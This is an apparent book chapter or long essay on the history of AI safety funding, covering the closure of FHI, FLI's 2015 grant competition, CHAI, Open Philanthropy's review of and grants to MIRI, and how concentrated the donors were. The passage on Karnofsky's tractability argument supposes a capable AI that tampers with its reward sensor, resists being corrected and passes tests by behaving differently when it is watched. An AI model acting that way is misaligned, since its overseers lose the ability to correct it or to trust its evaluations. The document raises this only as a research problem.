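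Some of the criticism came from inside FHI. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year. In his report, Sandberg concedes much of the criticism, writing that FHI hadn't put enough effort into university politics and had several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university.

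In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic had found an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, in which he called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email played no part in the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

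The dates support him up to a point, since the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had been consulted before the controversy for a review of FHI's position said its relations with the faculty and university were already "highly dysfunctional" then. The commenter also thought the affair couldn't have helped FHI win allies. That seems right, because FHI lost its director for seven months while its staff were looking for a way to save it.

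The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the end, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similarly broad interests, was still in the same faculty when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. So the faculty was willing to house research on humanity's long-term prospects, at least when it looked like philosophy and the researchers did the required paperwork.

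### A grant competition

The Future of Life Institute avoided most of these problems by paying academics to work on AI safety in the jobs they already had, instead of trying to build something inside a university.

The competition grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI researchers met people worried about the technology's long-term risks. FLI organised it with help from CSER, and Tallinn paid for it, according to CSER (2015). The conference led to a document on research priorities and an open letter calling for work on AI that is "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did DeepMind's founders. Elon Musk, who attended the conference, said this agreement among researchers had persuaded him to act, and promised FLI $10 million. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest for economics, law, ethics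 and policy.

FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first competition and invited proposals for research projects and for centres. Nearly 300 teams or individuals applied. Expert reviewers read the first-round applications, FLI asked the better applicants for a second proposal, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that one of the foundation's programme officers read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, the foundation told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, which helped FLI plan the second round. The foundation's representatives then sat in on the panel's meeting, looked at the proposals near the cut-off, and settled on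 a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund everything the panel had put in its strongest group.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* named 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million over up to three years. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. Four grants for conferences and training totalled about $450,000. That left roughly $5 million for research projects, or around $150,000 each.

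Three financial rules affected who applied and who won.

Musk's money came in equal instalments, so FLI could spend at most $2 million of it in each of three years. This made the full $6 million almost impossible to use. Most applicants asked for the same amount each year, so only a set of projects that all lasted three years could have used up the budget. A one-year project costing $100,000, for example, would take that much of the first year's $2 million and leave $100,000 unused in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money had no such limit and could pay for shorter projects. The foundation also suggested that some applicants spread their work over more years, and many agreed.

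The second rule capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15 percent. American research universities usually charge the government far more. The cap left more of each grant for research, but a professor might have to persuade the university to accept it. Some applicants weren't sure whether or when to start negotiating.

The third was advice more than a rule. At the suggestion of its first-round reviewers, FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This lowered budgets, but the proposals took just as long to write. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out because the likely funding didn't justify the effort. They stayed, but others from leading institutions, whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong, withdrew between the rounds. The advice can't have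 been applied strictly, because the average award was above $100,000. A year later, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had about $340,000 from FLI.

Open Philanthropy thought these pressures might partly explain why some of the newest topics, deep learning in particular, were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. It was guessing, because it never got to ask the people who had withdrawn. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was already behind much of the field's recent progress, and companies went on to build their most capable systems with it. If the guess is right, badly explained budgeting advice helped steer the first large academic programme on AI safety away from deep learning.

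### Four of the projects

The winners had little in common beyond an interest in keeping AI safe. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed algorithms that would detect when the world no longer matched an AI system's model of it. Ordinary systems can deal with uncertainty about possibilities their designers listed in advance, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a self-driving car, but they tend to fail when something happens that nobody thought to list. Dietterich called this an "unknown unknown". A system with such an algorithm would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the most useful of the rest or ask a person for help.

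Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems, including robots, to explain their decisions to people. Her project had an obvious immediate use for people who work beside robots. Open Philanthropy also liked its longer-term value, because people may no longer be able to follow how AI systems reach their conclusions as the systems become more capable, and researchers who mainly want better performance may not prioritize this problem.

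Owain Evans, at Oxford, worked on value learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do or say. Existing algorithms assumed that people always choose the best available way to get what they want, so a machine that saw someone put off a tax return until the last night would conclude that they preferred to do it then. Evans planned to write algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and limited ability to plan, test them on real data, and compare the results with people's own accounts of their preferences. He also planned to ask whether a machine could ever learn all human values this way.

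Benja Fallenstein at MIRI proposed to study simplified mathematical models of the safety problems that very powerful AI would raise, so that alignment work could start before anyone knew how to build such AI. This was MIRI's usual work, and it shows that the panel didn't fund only mainstream academics. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged on quality, without favouring universities or the older AI safety groups.

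Dietterich and Veloso could have described their projects to colleagues without mentioning superintelligence, Evans nearly could have, and Fallenstein couldn't. Open Philanthropy wanted this range because, it said, it was too early to know which directions would matter, so people from different backgrounds should work on different parts of the problem. It is hard to say how much alignment research the $7 million funded, because other winners studied the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, and who should be liable when a machine breaks the law.

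The figure of 300 applicants also doesn't measure how strong the proposals were. When Open Philanthropy read them, it found fewer very strong ones than FLI's early summary had led it to expect, though it was still pleased with the overall quality. But it thought FLI had been in an awkward position, since FLI was asking it for money while advising it on how to spend that money.

FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas later looked most promising. In 2018 it ran a second, smaller competition, which gave about $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

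### A centre among computer scientists

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). A center is more permanent than a grant to a professor, who may go back to other work when the grant ends after a few years.

Russell, the centre's director, had co-written one of the most widely used textbooks on AI, so anyone who had studied the subject was likely to know his name. That was not true of anyone at MIRI or FHI. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Two other Berkeley computer scientists, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, joined him, along with the Berkeley psychologist Tom Griffiths and two professors each from Cornell and the University of Michigan. Much of their planned research was on value learning. They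 also wanted to study how a machine should handle goals that contain words like "health", which nobody can fully define and the machine can only partly observe.

Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and let people already working on it spend more time on it. It also wanted a well-funded group at a major university to establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. It had the impression, from its early study of how philanthropists had built new academic fields, that those who succeeded had very often funded new centres.

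Besides the FLI grant, Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but most of this money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic science. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, which was months away and would probably be a rejection, given the competition. It knew of nobody else likely to provide substantial funding soon, and it understood that Russell wouldn't announce a centre without that funding.

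The grant was generous by the standards of the field in 2016, but it was less than Russell thought the centre could spend. He thought it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, while the grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy forecast at the time a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. To spend that much, CHAI would have to find other donors or use up its five-year grant early.

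In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, to pay for more research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives this sum and notes that it was updated in April 2024, so the original figure may have been different. The grant averages about $2.4 million a year, double the earlier rate but well short of Russell's $7 million. The two grants total $17.5 million over ten years, close to the dollar value of the single grant Open Philanthropy made to FHI in 2018.

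### Students, standing and paperwork

CHAI benefited greatly from having doctoral students from the start. A computer science department admits new ones every year, and a professor who cares about alignment can suggest thesis problems in it. In November 2016, three months after the launch, CHAI's researchers released *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper on when a machine would let people turn it off. Its first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student. Rohin Shah, another Berkeley student, started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of research. He opened it to the public in April 2018, after a similar series of emails inside CHAI.

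FHI had no ready supply of students for this work. Philosophy students rarely wanted to write machine-learning papers, and when the institute advertised jobs, it often found the applicants too attached to narrow topics. From 2018 it paid for doctoral students in other parts of Oxford, in subjects from engineering to zoology, and ran a two-year programme in which young researchers could find a subject of their own. This worked well until the hiring freeze stopped the institute from taking on new researchers. FLI's grants could also support students, but for at most three years, and an American doctorate usually takes longer.

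For very little money, FLI got the public support of some of the most senior people in AI. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, and Veloso was a past president. Another grant winner, Francesca Rossi, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. She said the programme filled a gap in international funding. A young researcher who saw those names had less reason to fear that working on AI safety would ruin their career. CHAI's standing depended much more on Russell. This made it hard to copy, because Open Philanthropy itself said there was nobody else quite like him to build a second centre around.

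FHI's standing came from Oxford. In the institute's last years, its staff discussed leaving the university, joining one of its colleges, or moving to the physics faculty. Ough reports that they valued the connection with Oxford too much to want to leave, even while their own faculty was preventing them from hiring.

Working in a university also gave researchers more contact with critics, though how much depended on the arrangement. FLI had AI experts review proposals before awarding grants. CHAI's researchers submitted papers to the same conferences as their department colleagues and faced the same referees. At FHI, the pressure to publish in journals weakened as its private income grew. Bostrom wanted to protect his staff from distractions, and the arrangement gave him and others time for long, unusual projects unsuited to journals. But FHI also produced fewer journal papers as a result,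 and its faculty did not know how to judge other kinds of work.

Hiring was slow at both centres. At Oxford, outside academics sat on appointment panels, salaries had to fit the university's scale, and a senior researcher whose home subject wasn't philosophy was almost impossible to appoint. Dismissing anyone was just as hard, so FHI hired on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of people. CHAI opened in August 2016 and appointed its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Critch came from MIRI and had been on leave to help set up the centre. The delay did less harm than it would have at FHI, because professors and students were already doing CHAI's research.

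That difference probably mattered more than the quality of the administrators. At Berkeley, computer scientists judged other computer scientists, and an alignment paper could count towards a degree or a promotion like any other paper. At Oxford, philosophers had to approve hiring programmers, biologists and policy analysts for an institute whose purpose many of the philosophers didn't share. Allan Dafoe's AI governance team, which had become FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and kept growing while FHI shrank.

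## How did Open Philanthropy choose what to fund?

Much of the growth at Oxford and Berkeley depended on Open Philanthropy. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Staff investigated and recommended grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, usually paid for them. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had advised donors in 2012 not to give to MIRI.

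### Three tests for a cause

Open Philanthropy chose causes before it chose grantees. It asked how important a cause was, how much other funders neglected it, and how tractable it was, meaning whether extra work could achieve anything. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that the risks of advanced AI met all three criteria, and said the foundation's senior staff would spend more time on them that year than on any other cause.

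Karnofsky's argument for importance relied on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could do this without matching people at everything, for example by greatly speeding up science. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was only fairly confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at no less than 1 percent. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely. But he thought the stakes were so much higher than in the foundation's work on American policy that even a small chance of catastrophe justified the attention.

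Without the 20-year forecast, AI would not have been such a high priority. Karnofsky based little of it on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers seemed to him off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three early-career machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that he might be in an "echo chamber". He had no written record of most of these conversations, so outsiders couldn't check how he had reached the forecast.

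Open Philanthropy also considered work on AI risks neglected. Companies and universities spent heavily on AI, but few organisations worked on its risks, and those that did had few staff with much experience in mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of FLI's grant competition, had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He acknowledged that this could change, since several AI companies had expressed interest in the problem and might end up doing all the useful work.

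Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main doubt. If advanced AI was many decades away and would look nothing like existing systems, research done now would probably be useless by the time it was needed. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast, since AI that arrived soon would be more likely to resemble existing systems. Researchers had also shown him problems they could start on immediately, including one in reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, like the CoastRunners agent, learns from the game's score and has no way to tamper with it. A far more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, and then try to stop anyone from changing it back. It might pass every test beforehand because it couldn't reach the sensor during testing. Researchers could already try to design a learning method without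 this flaw. Karnofsky thought that even if their solutions didn't last, the work would leave more people who understood the subject.

His staff also looked for critics. They asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but these conversations may have understated the scepticism in the field, because a few prominent researchers they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

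### Twelve reviewers

At that point Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but few places to spend it. MIRI was one of the few organisations that worked only on AI risk and could use a grant immediately, but it was very hard to judge. Its research often fell outside any academic field, so hardly anyone who hadn't worked with MIRI had the background to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review in 2016.

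MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the foundation's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what another new researcher might contribute. This also helped to exclude older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, anyone could in principle calculate the trillionth digit of π, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 that it is 5. A reasoner who hasn't done the calculation should presumably say 10 percent. MIRI wanted a theory of how to assign such probabilities well.

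The other result, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe, and each later version must follow the same rule. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious approach, because a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, and so can't be used to fully verify a successor that reasons in the same system. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of systems, to any chosen depth, in which each system can be used to verify the next. This required assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and deeper towers require more of them. They implemented the tower in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

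Seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged whether the results were new, difficult and well argued. Four of the foundation's technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) judged the same things, and also whether the research would help make AI safe. The fifth result, an early form of logical induction, had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, heard a presentation of it. Dewey, a former research associate of MIRI, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, mainly trying to understand why it would make AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

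### What they found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, and that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, since some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

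Karnofsky had made AI a priority largely because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, so MIRI's theory looked weakest in the scenario that worried the foundation most. His advisers Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had also helped him form that forecast. The outside professors could check the advisers' opinion of the mathematics, but they did not independently check whether the mathematics mattered for AI safety.

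The reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, the foundation compared everything it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper impressed the reviewers most. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a self-updating program, and that it might fail at that scale. Both advisers who read the paper doubted that it addressed a real problem, because they expected future AI to reason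 mostly by rules of thumb or learned habits, with little formal proof. One still thought it about as promising as other safety research, including FLI proposals, while the other thought it less promising than usual.

### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and said it would probably renew the grant.

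The foundation gave MIRI a grant despite its doubts about the research, partly because it thought its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the problem longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research. If the research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to support it in the foundation's place. The foundation also wanted to recognise MIRI's past work, since MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001 and had helped other useful researchers and organisations get started. Some of MIRI's staff had begun to work on machine learning, which the advisers might like better. A small part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

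The foundation also had reservations about how MIRI communicated. It wanted to attract mainstream researchers, and believed that MIRI's odd and undiplomatic style had made some of them more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that people would associate them with MIRI if they worked on it.

Open Philanthropy could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". Funders more often base a grant on what a project costs, but Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants and expected other donors to read its assessment closely, so it worried about what a large grant would seem to endorse. It expected to give similar amounts to academics who were good but not among the very best. Its grant to CHAI that year provided more than twice as much annually.

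### MIRI's predictions

Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the reviews before they began. In an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), he gives the probability that outside reviewers would call each paper "bad", "meh" or "good".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Interesting area, modest result |
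| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds very little; gaps in a proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

MIRI said the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, the bad reviews are weak evidence against the research. Open Philanthropy recorded this objection but couldn't think of a better method to add to its review.

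Soares's predictions were good overall, but the ones he got wrong weaken MIRI's case. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 percent chance of a good outside review, and it got the best one. The paper was about computer-checked proof, an established field, and had appeared at one of that field's conferences. So an outsider could recognise good work by MIRI, at least when it used familiar methods. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several problems in a proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* and could not confirm the paper's main theorem, but suspected that the proof could be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

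Soares argued more convincingly that the papers on logical uncertainty should be read together. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π will think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3. MIRI was surprised to find that the simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and its attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Reviewers who judged each paper separately could easily miss this connection, and logical induction was the one result that no outsider reviewed. Soares also thought that a game theory paper, which wasn't among the five, would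 have done better, and he gave it at least a 40 percent chance of a good review.

In comments written before the review, Yudkowsky argued that the methods people could one day use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores. He said a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would see one and think "Oh I could have thought of that". This may be true of some great ideas, but trivial ideas get the same reaction, so MIRI's supporters still needed another way to tell the two apart.

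Soares and the advisers disagreed more about AI than about mathematics. They all expected that the people who built the first smarter-than-human systems would probably not understand in any principled way how those systems reasoned. Soares thought this would make alignment extremely hard, and that basic research might change which kind of AI people built first. The advisers were more hopeful than he was that people could align systems nobody fully understood, but they saw less chance of changing the direction of the whole field.

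One adviser gave work on double Q-learning as an example of the research he would rather see. Q-learning, a popular form of reinforcement learning, systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this error, and researchers had recently used it to improve modern systems. Soares agreed that this work was worthwhile but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He was in effect applying the foundation's test of neglectedness to individual research problems. The advisers would reply that people can neglect a problem because it doesn't matter.

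### The outside debate

Donors argued about the review online. One critic could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI. He asked how MIRI would persuade the rest of the AI field if 100 hours of effort hadn't persuaded Dewey. He bet $1,000 that the foundation's next assessment would be no more favourable.

Another donor, who knew many doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, thought the comparison with an unsupervised student was unfair. He thought MIRI's main achievement was turning vague worries into technical problems, and that the proofs may be easy once someone has done that. Soares gave some evidence for this view when he said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week and that the hard part had been noticing what existing theories lacked. The donor gave his own money to MIRI that year, partly because more mainstream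 work on AI safety now had other funders.

The review may also have affected MIRI's other income. With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 in its two 2015 campaigns. Soares worried that donors might expect Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or might think Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less.

Dewey explained his view in more detail in 2017. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He estimated a 20 percent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that researchers had done little other alignment work. He then lowered this to 10 percent because he expected other methods to make the theory unnecessary. He was most hopeful about training a system to reason in ways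 that people demonstrate or approve of, since this would suit existing machine learning. But he thought a 10 percent chance was enough to justify some support for research that few others would pay for. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work, and he was ambivalent about paying it to do more.

### From one grant to four

In October 2017, a year after the first grant, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, much closer to the sum it had rejected in 2016. The foundation now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

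Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its large grant to MIRI. First, a researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, by then a finished paper. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with such qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's work. Second, it had made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. The critic lost his bet, and his $1,000 went to MIRI.

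Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research because of most of its technical advisers' opinions. But one reviewer had given it a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and that was enough for a funder willing to accept many failures for an occasional large success. The decision put a lot of weight on that reviewer. A funder that asks enough people will eventually find someone who likes almost any proposal, though Open Philanthropy had set demanding criteria for whose opinion counted.

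In February 2019, while its 2017 grant to MIRI was still running, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a new one. An addition that November brought the new grant to $2,652,500 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The 2020 grant was $7,703,750, more than the three earlier grants combined. The four grants gave MIRI about $14.6 million for general support.

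By 2019 MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results, so outside professors could no longer review its new work as they had in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also said in 2016 that a renewal after two years would probably need a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. Its published reasons for the 2019 grant don't include any of these.

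### Professors and students

The foundation gave universities a different kind of support. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) described its strategy as field-building. Dewey compared a world in which transformative AI surprises everyone with one in which experts have spent years thinking about it and criticising each other's work, and he thought a good outcome much more likely in the second. The foundation couldn't test directly which grants would prevent a catastrophe, but it could count the people in the field and judge their quality, although a field can grow without solving its main problem.

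Dewey saw the lack of alignment research in universities as a problem whose parts depended on each other. Students needed professors who would supervise them, professors needed interested students, and both needed workshops where they could agree on which questions mattered. But machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills, so money could help directly. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, because no department had the right people.

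Besides CHAI, the largest academic grants by mid-2017 included one to Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. The institute was one of the world's main centres of deep learning, a field Open Philanthropy had found under-represented among FLI's winners. The foundation also funded machine-learning groups at Stanford and, apart from CHAI, at Berkeley. These grants typically paid for part of a professor's time and much of several students' time. Some other professors got smaller planning grants, which gave them and the foundation's staff time to find where their interests overlapped.

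FLI had run an open competition, but Dewey preferred long conversations with each professor and their students, because the foundation's interests were "a little bit unusual and a little bit difficult to communicate about". He wanted research on reward learning, which is a kind of value learning, and on making systems reliable, so that they don't suddenly behave differently in situations that weren't covered in training. Academics were easier to interest in these topics than he had expected. The foundation asked grantees and possible grantees to give talks on alignment at a workshop, and found that they soon connected the subject with their existing research.

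This approach made professors less likely to take the money and relabel an old project as safety research. But it took a lot of staff time, and professors had to come to share some of the foundation's views on which problems mattered, so a mistaken view could spread to several universities at once.

In 2017 the foundation was also planning a fellowship for doctoral students, which began in 2018. Students funded through a professor's grant usually have to work on something close to the professor's project, while a fellowship pays them directly and gives them more freedom to explore. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students who had started on these problems early. He also thought supporting students was among the best ways to prepare in case advanced AI arrived soon, because they already had many of the skills and could start immediately.

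By then, a main criterion for AI grants was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years. The university grants fitted this criterion well, but the foundation's own advisers thought MIRI's original agenda didn't. Dewey also thought the agenda was much less likely than other alignment work to attract AI researchers to the field. The foundation valued MIRI mostly for taking a different approach, in case most of the deep learning researchers it funded shared a mistaken assumption.

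## What followed from having few donors?

By the late 2010s, Open Philanthropy was giving much more to alignment research than anyone else. It could therefore afford to support approaches it doubted, such as MIRI's. However, researchers it turned down had few other funders to ask.

### One large funder

By one estimate, spending on AI safety reached about $40 million in 2019, around four times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the 2020 figure between $10 million and $50 million, so nobody was measuring the field's spending very precisely. The 2019 estimate relies on Open Philanthropy's list of grants, so it can't be used to work out the foundation's share.

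The fullest breakdown by funder covers 2024 grants for work on the risks of advanced AI. It excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams.

| Funder | Estimated AI safety grants, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | 57% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2m | 12% |
| National Science Foundation | $10m | 9% |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | $9.9m | 9% |
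| Future of Life Institute | $5m | 4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m | 4% |
| AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies set up | $3m | 3% |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and others | $2.5m | 2% |

Without the government money and the two company programmes, Open Philanthropy's share rises from 57 to 72 percent. Those three sources didn't exist in 2018, so the foundation may well have been at least as dominant then.

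The share for any single year depends on when one counts a grant, because Open Philanthropy often pays for several years at once. Its 2021 grant to CHAI counts entirely towards that year, although CHAI would have spent about a fifth of it in each of five years. The foundation therefore looks unusually generous in 2021 and less generous in the next four years. A moving average helps a little. If each year's figure is 40 percent of that year's grants plus 60 percent of the previous year's average, the CHAI grant adds 40 percent of its value to the figure for 2021, 24 percent to 2022 and 14 percent to 2023. This is smoother but still counts too much of the money too early.

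Some of Open Philanthropy's money is counted under the names of other funders that regranted it. The foundation provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, and a quarter of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. If the same proportions held in 2024, adding these sums to Open Philanthropy's total would bring its share to about 61 percent. Whether to add them depends on whether one is measuring who supplied the money or who chose the projects, because other people chose the projects these sums funded.

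Open Philanthropy's share is smaller if the field is defined more broadly. The table leaves out nearly all university research that these funders didn't pay for. Estimates of that research's value run from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much ordinary work on transparency or robustness counts as relevant to alignment. At $64 million, Open Philanthropy's share would be 36 percent, though it would still have given nearly five times as much as the next-largest private funder.

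One large gift barely affects these figures. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency with a nominal value of $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023, but in 2024 FLI's grant programmes came to only about $5 million a year.

### Smaller funds and people without jobs

Jaan Tallinn was the most important private donor after Moskovitz and Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he mainly finances, gave about $53 million to AI safety between 2019 and 2023, more than half of it in 2023. It usually holds two funding rounds a year. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

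Having a second donor made some organisations less dependent on the first. MIRI, for example, could count on Tallinn and on cryptocurrency donors who liked its research more than Open Philanthropy's advisers did. But Tallinn and Open Philanthropy often funded the same organisations, including Redwood Research and FAR AI, another safety nonprofit. Tallinn also provided most of the money for the first round of Lightspeed Grants, a separate fund that started in 2022, so anyone who applied to both of his funds was asking for money from the same donor.

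The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, and many went to individuals. This was unusual because a research grant normally goes to a university that employs the researcher, so a person without a post can't apply. The fund could pay such a person directly. A programmer might ask for enough money to study machine learning for a few months, change careers, or work alone on a research question. Many people first did a project under a mentor in a training programme such as AI Safety Camp or MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), then applied to the fund for money to continue.

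Researchers could publish online without a university affiliation. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, describes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as central platforms for parts of the community, but it does not cover their contents. A good post there might help its writer get another grant or a job at a nonprofit.

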